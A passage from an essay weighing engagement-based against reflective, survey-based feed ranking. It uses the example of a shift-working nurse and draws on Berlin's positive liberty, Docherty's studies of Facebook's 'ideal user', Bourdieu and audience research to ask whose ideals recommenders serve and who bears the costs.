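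The engineer also defended judging by subscriptions. Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, however much people watch, so if people pay for what they want, the company's interests should match theirs. The argument is stronger for Netflix than for a feed funded by advertising, since people usually think more about paying a monthly bill than about watching another clip. But people also subscribe out of aspiration. Milkman and colleagues cite a study of health clubs in which many members on flat-fee contracts would have saved money by paying per visit, which the economists who ran it attributed to present bias. A flat-fee service can profit from such customers. Quickflix, for example, paid the postage, so it saved money when a film sat unwatched.

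### What platforms report about surveys and retention

The best evidence against the worry about cancellation comes from platform staff at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, 18 experts across seven platforms reached a consensus there that using item-level surveys in ranking can improve retention, meaning how much people keep coming back.

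Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious in the workshop paper itself. They write that several platforms had at least one survey model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, but that other surveys had shown no such link. The results, they add, depended on the wording of the question and on whether the platform measured retention by views or by sessions. They knew of no clear public evidence about the link.

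Some evidence has appeared since, all from Meta. The company says that adding its survey about interests to the ranking of Facebook Reels improved retention, but its announcement gives no figure. Bakhshi and colleagues measured a small rise in sessions from ranking by whether people expected to return. They also found that this expectation was more closely related to a video being worth someone's time for topics such as learning and do-it-yourself, and to it matching their interests for topics such as celebrities and fashion. Two of the paper's overall correlations fall outside the confidence intervals printed beside them, so its exact figures need some caution.

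These reports are good evidence that a platform can give survey answers some weight without driving people away. They don't answer the engineer's question about a ranking that mostly follows what people say they want, because Meta's survey predictions change a video's ranking only modestly and no survey here included a question about what people would ideally watch.

### Why retention is an imperfect judge

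Retention takes a long time to measure properly. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. The terms with the biggest effects were those that penalised clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, so an ordinary test would have favoured the worse feed. A feed based on stated preferences could likewise lose people in its first month and gain them later, or the reverse.

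Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by engagement also retains users better than chronological ranking does. In experiments in 2020, people given a mostly chronological feed spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram over three months. If we accept retention as proof that surveys serve users, we also have to accept that ranking by predicted clicks serves them better than showing the newest posts first.

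A platform can also fail this test by helping someone. Anwar and colleagues designed their recommender to let people leave when they have something better to do, and they note that Reed Hastings counted sleep among Netflix's competitors when he ran the company. A system trained to bring the nurse back works against her interests on nights when she would be better off asleep.

Companies rely on retention partly because ranking changes seldom affect more direct measures. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the changes and a group that had gone six months without them. Cunningham and colleagues caution that platforms may still affect well-being, since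 experiments on individual users miss changes in what publishers produce. But a company probably couldn't tell from surveys like these whether a new ranking had improved the nurse's life.

### Who uses the controls

Most platforms at the workshop said that no more than a few percent of users ever used controls other than following accounts, even though controls seem to avoid many of these problems by letting people change their own feeds. On Twitter, between 1 and 10 percent of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed.

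The engineer takes low use as a reason why controls often fail. It is less clear whether low use also means that people are content, because defaults strongly affect which settings people end up with. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72 percent of people turned it on themselves, but 35 percent left it on when it was the default. So about a third of people accepted hidden counts, though almost none would have asked for them. The other 65 percent evidently found the setting and turned it off, which suggests that people will use a control when they mind the default enough. If the nurse has never adjusted her feed, she may be satisfied with it, or she may be like the third who accepted the default.

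One platform increased participation as much as tenfold with prompts and more visible controls. Even a control that few people use can improve other people's feeds. Facebook users gave negative reactions about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones, but the company used clicks on the small "X" in the corner of posts to train a model that predicted dislikes. With that model in the ranking, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3 percent and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent. But some people report or block posts to hurt the account behind them, so platforms have to limit how much any one person's reactions count.

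Facebook's newer controls are still mostly buttons. Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) describes a "Not Interested" button that Meta introduced alongside a new algorithm in October 2025. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, people can also hide a reel to see fewer like it, and saving or sharing one can bring them more. People who want reels that are not personalised have to search for them in a separate tab. The nurse would have to say she was not interested in renovation to see less of it, and she might see more if she shared a clip with a friend who was redoing her kitchen.

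A user could explain in her own words what she wants, for example that she enjoys certain clips but wants only a few on work nights. Workshop participants expected that generative AI might make such requests possible, though they called this part of their discussion speculative. They doubted that people who ignore simple buttons would write full sentences, and thought the system might not know enough about each post to act on the requests.

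The live test in *Shape Your Feed* suggests that such requests help mainly when people use them to reject something. Rejections are probably the easiest requests to carry out. The nurse's request is harder because the system would need to know which nights she works, and she would have to remember to tell it when her shifts changed.

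## Whose ideal self the recommender serves

Even a platform that knew which nights the nurse works would need some idea of what a good evening looks like for her. Critics who call reflective ranking elitist suspect that this idea comes from people who work regular hours, read long articles and design software.

The charge combines three claims that need different evidence: that designers supply the ideal, that the ideal reflects the tastes of an educated class, and that it mainly burdens people with little time, money or energy. Company documents can show where an ideal came from. Testing the second claim would require comparing what people of different classes say they would ideally watch, and testing the third would require measuring how each group fares under the new feed. One claim can be true without the others, since a feed based entirely on nurses' own answers could still serve nurses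 badly.

### Overruling people in their own name

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described the danger in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), which contrasts negative liberty with positive liberty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, a person has negative liberty when nothing obstructs her, and positive liberty when she can take control of her own life.

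Berlin thought positive liberty had gone wrong by small steps. People begin with the harmless wish to be their own masters. They notice that they can also be slaves to their passions, which suggests that one part of a person should rule and another obey. They identify the ruling part with reason or long-term planning and call it the "real" or "ideal" self. The part that pursues immediate pleasures has to obey. Somebody else can then claim to know what the real self wants, and override the actual person in the belief that her real self has chosen this.

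Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were better informed. But he rejected the further claim that they are still free because their real selves have agreed. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if she were different with what she actually chooses.

If a platform told the nurse that it thought news reports would do her good, she could disagree. Disagreeing would be much harder if it told her that she really wanted them, because it could treat watching a report as confirmation and skipping one as giving in to temptation. Berlin explained the appeal of such claims in a 1962 television interview, which his literary archive reprints on its page about *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He said that if people believe the source of control lies in themselves, the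 amount of control comes to seem comparatively unimportant.

A feed is far less coercive than the tyrannies Berlin had in mind, since the nurse can search for her clips or close the app. Most measures of reflective preference also start from something she said or did, whereas Berlin's real self may want things she has never heard of. The danger increases as the platform relies less on her own words. A limit she set on her phone is plainly hers, but a predicted survey answer is a guess based partly on other people. The considered preferences that Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues describe come closest to Berlin's real self, because nobody can observe them and the nurse would have no answer of her own to cite if the platform got them wrong.

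*What (If Anything) is Wrong with Positive Liberty?* finds Berlin's worries reasonable for any concept of liberty but not compelling against the positive one in particular. Berlin conceded that people could twist negative liberty in the same way, by protecting only a "real" self from interference. A company that ranks by clicks can also overrule a user by appealing to her real wishes, as when the nurse asks for fewer clips and the company replies that her viewing shows what she really wants. Berlin's argument therefore supports giving her a way to contradict the platform, whether it ranks by clicks or by what she says she wants to want.

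In a footnote, Berlin discussed the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green's definition of true freedom as the power to make the best of oneself. On that definition, a man loses nothing that matters if someone takes away a pleasure that would not have helped him do that. Berlin asked in brackets "in whose view" the pleasure would not have helped.

### Who supplies the ideal

At Facebook, the view of users' ideal selves was partly the company's own. Niall Docherty, who studies data and society at the University of Sheffield, has spent years examining what Facebook meant by healthy use. In *Facebook's ideal user* (2020), he analysed executives' public statements, the company's design blogs, and the psychological research it cited or produced. He borrowed from script analysis, a method for finding designers' assumptions about who will use a product and how.

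Docherty found that Facebook repeatedly contrasted active use, such as commenting, messaging and liking, with passive use, or scrolling without responding. A company blog post in 2017 compared passive scrolling to watching television. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that interacting with friends was associated with long-term health and happiness, while passively consuming content might be harmful.

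Docherty traced this standard to its sources. In a 2016 paper, Moira Burke, a psychologist at Facebook, and Robert Kraut assumed that people benefit from social interaction, which they supported partly with evolutionary psychology, and described keeping up relationships as an investment of time and energy. Facebook's earliest studies of well-being also relied on the idea of social capital, the help and resources people can get through those they know. The studies took this idea from the sociologist James Coleman, who wanted to apply economists' principle of rational action to social life. Another sociologist, Pierre Bourdieu, had argued that what people gain from their social circles depends heavily on their class. Docherty objects that Facebook's version left out class and made well-being look like the result of each user's choices.

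The company also built the standard into its News Feed. It ranked posts higher if it predicted they would start conversations, and it enlarged the like, comment and share icons. Adam Mosseri, then in charge of the News Feed, wrote in 2016 that increasing interaction was right for users and "good for our business". By this standard, a nurse who lies on the sofa watching clips without interacting is using Facebook unhealthily and would do better to comment on them.

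Docherty's analysis shows that a company can present an ideal user as a scientific finding when that ideal is also profitable, but not that the ideal is wrong. People may well feel better for talking to their friends, even if Facebook profits from it. Public documents are also an uncertain guide to why engineers made a change, and Docherty says he did not investigate how users responded. But there is little sign that the ideal did people good, since Facebook's 2018 shift toward meaningful social interactions made no measurable difference to general well-being.

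Facebook's healthy user also comments and shares a lot, so she is close to the ideal user of a feed that ranks by engagement. Advocates of reflective ranking usually want platforms to accept less engagement where it conflicts with what people endorse, but some of their proposals would still let designers choose the ideal. Morewedge and colleagues suggest training algorithms on people who make better decisions or are in a desired state, such as safer drivers or happier users. Safe driving has a fairly clear standard, because we can count crashes. But to recommend what to watch in the evening, someone at the platform would have to decide which users count as happy, and the nurse would get recommendations based on what those users watch. If they are happy partly because they finish work at five, their choices may be a poor guide for someone who finishes at eleven.

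Advocates can reply that a system could learn each user's ideal from that user's answers, which would make the ideal the user's own. Khambatta and colleagues came close to this with models that used each participant's answers about 42 posts. Working platforms have far fewer answers per person. At Kuaishou, fewer than one video view in 10,000 produces a survey response, so a user who watched 100 videos a day would give at most three or four responses a year. If a model gave equal weight to four responses from that user and 20 from people with similar viewing histories, five-sixths of the data behind the user's ideal would come from other people.

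Those people aren't designers either, and their answers may predict the nurse's quite well. But designers choose how the question is worded and how much the answers count, which can change the result. The nurse has only a small influence over her own ideal.

Engagement-based ranking also depends on somebody's picture of the user. Morewedge and colleagues point out that every algorithm is built on a psychological model of what the user is doing. A platform that weights shares heavily, for example, assumes that sharing a clip means a lot to the nurse, without asking her whether it does. In a summary of his book *Healthy Users*, Docherty (2025) argues that social media interfaces already push people toward self-promotion and social competition. He also criticises nudges, designs that steer people's choices without removing options, as a hidden form of control. Any order of items is a nudge in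 this sense, so a platform can't escape the criticism by going back to ranking by clicks.

The claim that designers supply the ideal is true of Facebook's healthy user and would be true of a feed modelled on happy strangers. It is only partly true of a feed that learns from survey answers, because users describe the ideal in their answers, although designers choose the question and how much weight the answers get. A platform could give the nurse more say by publishing both and letting her change the weight.

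### Highbrow and lowbrow

Users' own answers may still reflect a ranking of tastes they learned from people with more status. The reformers' vocabulary is a reason to suspect this. Morewedge and colleagues contrast "highbrow" watch lists with "lowbrow" streaming, and Milkman and colleagues put "highbrow" in the title of their DVD study.

The argument for reflective ranking does not depend on these words. If the nurse saved horror films on Sunday and then streamed war documentaries all week, her plans and her viewing would conflict in the same way, and a feed that followed her plans would show her horror films. But the words do reveal which conflicts the writers expect to find. Researchers who expect people to neglect serious films may not look for people who plan to watch silly films and never get to them.

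A more recent complaint about streaming raises similar doubts. In *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions*, Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025) write that Netflix and Spotify optimise for "casual viewing" and "lean-back listening", roughly programmes and music that people can half-follow while doing something else. They say this leads to increasingly poor content and experiences. But if the nurse wants company while she cooks, a programme that would be dull with her full attention may be exactly right, and calling it poor applies a standard she isn't using.

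One version of the complaint avoids snobbery, and somebody who loves background television could share it. An hour of half-attention and an hour of full attention look the same in a record of viewing time. A company that relies on that record may make more and more programmes to have on while doing the laundry and fewer to sit down and watch, leaving people who want both with less to choose from.

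Two sociologists give different reasons to be careful with the word "ideally". In *Distinction* (1979), Bourdieu used French surveys from the 1960s to argue that tastes in music, films and food follow education and class, and that people use them to mark their position. He found that many lower-middle-class respondents respected prestigious works they hardly knew. On this account, the nurse's answer about how much she would ideally watch a documentary may reflect her knowledge of how highly other people rate documentaries. His theory also predicts that the gap between ideal and actual preferences will be largest among people who have learned to respect a culture they had little chance to enjoy.

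Herbert Gans, in *Popular Culture and High Culture* (1974), was more interested in what each public could get from its own culture. He allowed that high culture might offer more when judged apart from its audience, but thought it unfair to judge people's choices without considering their education and opportunities. He wanted more and better culture for every taste. This suggests that a recommender should use the nurse's reflective answers to find her better renovation clips before it uses them to replace those clips with news. Survey answers are also more trustworthy for comparing one renovation clip with another than for comparing clips with news.

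Both books are half a century old, and status works differently now. Richard Peterson and Roger Kern reported in 1996 that high-status Americans were increasingly cultural omnivores, who enjoyed popular forms as well as prestigious ones, so the nurse's managers may watch the same clips she does.

Bourdieu's theory could explain why people's ideals were fairly similar in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, since they may all have learned the same ranking. But their ideals would also be similar if people of all classes sincerely cared about their health, their savings and their families. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask people with different levels of education for their ideal ratings of the same items, along with their reasons. Bourdieu's explanation would gain support if people with less education gave prestigious items high ideal ratings but could say only that such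 things are good to watch. It would lose support if they could say what they wanted from the items. Without such evidence, critics have shown that the language of reflective ranking reflects social class, but not that people's ideals do.

### What people get from light media

Researchers who studied audiences in the 1980s found that people had good reasons for enjoying entertainment that critics looked down on. For *Reading the Romance* (1984), Janice Radway interviewed and surveyed American women who bought romance novels from the same bookseller. They valued reading as a rest from looking after their families and as time to themselves. Dorothy Hobson's *Soap Operas at Work* (1989) described how women in a sales office talked about soap operas at work and used the plots to discuss their own lives, so these conversations were part of what they got from the programmes.

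A survey about a single item can easily miss these benefits. If a platform asks the nurse whether a clip was worth her time, she may think about what she learned from it and forget that she sent it to a colleague who laughed about it for a week. Data on shares would capture part of this benefit, so engagement data can do better in this respect than a question about value.

The same research suggests that people anticipate other people's contempt. Radway's readers also defended their novels as a source of facts about history and distant places. In *Watching Dallas* (1985), Ien Ang analysed 42 letters from Dutch viewers who answered her advertisement about the American soap opera. Those who disliked the programme tended to condemn it confidently as commercial trash. Many who enjoyed it wrote defensively or claimed to watch it ironically. If a survey had asked these fans how much they would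 ideally watch *Dallas*, some would probably have given lower answers than their pleasure in it justified.

None of the three studies compared people by income or working hours. They also covered novels and broadcast television, which had stopping points, such as the end of a chapter for Radway's readers, whereas a feed continues until the user stops. The studies show that light entertainment can provide rest and company, but not how much of an evening on a feed provides either.

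Docherty's later work adds the views of people who use feeds. For his doctoral thesis, *Producing users online* (2020), he interviewed users as they scrolled through Facebook, and he developed the project into a book, *Healthy Users* (2025). According to a University of Sheffield article about the project, also titled *Healthy Users*, he recruited volunteers through social media advertisements and flyers in cafés, pubs, health centres and yoga studios. He asked them to narrate what they saw in their feeds and to say what they liked and disliked in terms of their well-being.

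People from a range of backgrounds had sophisticated criticisms of the pressures platforms put on them. Many knew that using social media less would do them good, but they said the available controls didn't work, and they felt helpless to change anything. This counts against the suggestion that only designers and professors disapprove of how people use their feeds.

Docherty says the artificial setting of the interviews let people reflect in a way they might not have done without him, so some of their criticisms may have formed as they talked. People who respond to a flyer in a yoga studio may also think about well-being more than most. And wanting to use Facebook less is different from wanting more serious posts on it, so the interviews support the nurse's right to a shorter evening online better than they support filling that evening with news.

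Critics who call reflection elitist can also end up claiming to know a user's real self, as when a nurse says she wants to follow the news and a critic replies that she has absorbed middle-class values. History gives reasons to hesitate before making that claim. Jonathan Rose's *The Intellectual Life of the British Working Classes* (2001) draws on the memoirs of workers who read classic literature after long days in mines and mills, often with great pleasure and sometimes against the advice of people who thought it was not for them. Protecting these workers from such ambitions would not have helped them.

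But contentment isn't decisive either. Sgarro and Ramachandran warn that people adapt to their situations, so someone with few opportunities may report being as satisfied as someone with many. The nurse may be happy with her clips because years ago she stopped expecting anything better from a weekday evening. A critic who defends her present tastes out of respect for her could be defending the effects of a bad work schedule. We can learn more by asking what she would watch if she were well rested and had the evening free than by deciding in advance which of her tastes is authentic.

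### Who bears the cost

A feed can also treat people unequally when they share its ideal. Docherty (2021), in *Digital Self-Control and the Neoliberalization of Social Media Well-Being*, makes the most direct argument for this. He examined platforms' announcements, self-help books, charities' advice and the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. The platforms and their critics disagreed about what causes the harm but recommended much the same remedy, self-control by users. Platforms offered timers and activity dashboards. The Center for Humane Technology, founded by former industry insiders, advised people to block notifications, turn their screens grey and keep devices out of some rooms.

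Docherty objects that such advice treats everyone as equally able to follow it. People can exercise if they have spare time, eat well if they have enough money and keep regular hours online if their work allows it. He draws on public health research linking poor mental and physical health to discrimination, low income and bad housing. His argument is a good reason to check whether the advice is harder for some people to follow, but he did not measure how much harder it is for a shift worker to use a timer.

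Reflective ranking partly answers his complaint. With a timer, the nurse has to make herself stop every night, while a feed that takes her plans into account does some of that work for her. But she still has to answer surveys, find the settings and update them. People with more free time will probably do more of this, so the system will have better information about their ideals than about hers.

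An invented case shows how a platform could make things worse for some users without noticing. Suppose 1,000 people all say on a Sunday that they would ideally watch a news report on weekday evenings, and the platform shows them one in place of a renovation clip. Their jobs affect what each item is worth to them at the time:

| | 800 office workers | 200 shift workers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the news report | 7 | 2 |
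| Value of the renovation clip | 5 | 7 |
| Change when the report replaces the clip | +2 | −5 |

The average user gains 0.6, so the test looks like a success. If 3 percent of the office workers and 1 percent of the shift workers answer a follow-up survey, the 26 respondents gain an average of about 1.5, which makes the test look even more successful. The platform would find the problem only if it compared users by their working hours, and its only clue to those hours might be viewing at unusual times.

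These numbers leave out any sleep the nurse loses to the clips. Ranking by engagement also harms some users more than others, and some of them are the same people. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user loses whatever else she could have done with the time she spends on each unwanted clip. If sleep is worth twice as much to a nurse with an early shift as to someone who can lie in, she loses twice as much from the same unwanted clips. Being tired may also make it harder to stop, which would increase the number of unwanted clips.

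People short of time and energy could lose out under either system. They would lose rest if reflective ranking gave them demanding material when they were worn out, and sleep if engagement-based ranking kept them watching. Nobody seems to have investigated which loss is larger for people using feeds.

Having little money also doesn't always mean having little time, so a feed that assumed all poorer users were exhausted would be replacing one stereotype with another. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst, in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007), found that between 1965 and 2003 leisure increased most for less-educated Americans, even as their wages fell behind. An unemployed warehouse worker may have more free time than a well-paid surgeon but be able to afford very few things to do with it.

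Sgarro and Ramachandran propose a standard that accounts for such differences. They follow Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges a person's situation by what she is able to do and be, and they reject both satisfaction surveys and engagement metrics. For the nurse, the important question would be whether she could realistically have spent the evening in other ways she values. By this standard, a surgeon who chooses clips over a concert might be in a very different position from a warehouse worker who has no alternative to clips, even if they watch the same feed.

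The approach has two problems as a guide to ranking. Sgarro and Ramachandran want people to examine critically which capabilities matter, but deliberation takes energy, and the people they are most concerned about may have the least to spare. They also think the approach suits digital public spaces better than commercial products, because people in a democracy have a say in how they interact with one another but not usually in what companies sell. The approach would then mostly not apply to "casual viewing" on Netflix.

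The claim about unequal burdens is plausible, and platforms are better placed to test it than the other two. They could report the effects of a change separately for people who mostly use the app late at night, and ask volunteers about their working hours. If shift workers were worse off, the platform could save the demanding items for their days off. Docherty would say that this still doesn't address the causes, and he recommends fairer distribution of wealth, stronger laws against discrimination and better housing. A more predictable rota might help the nurse more than any change to her feed.
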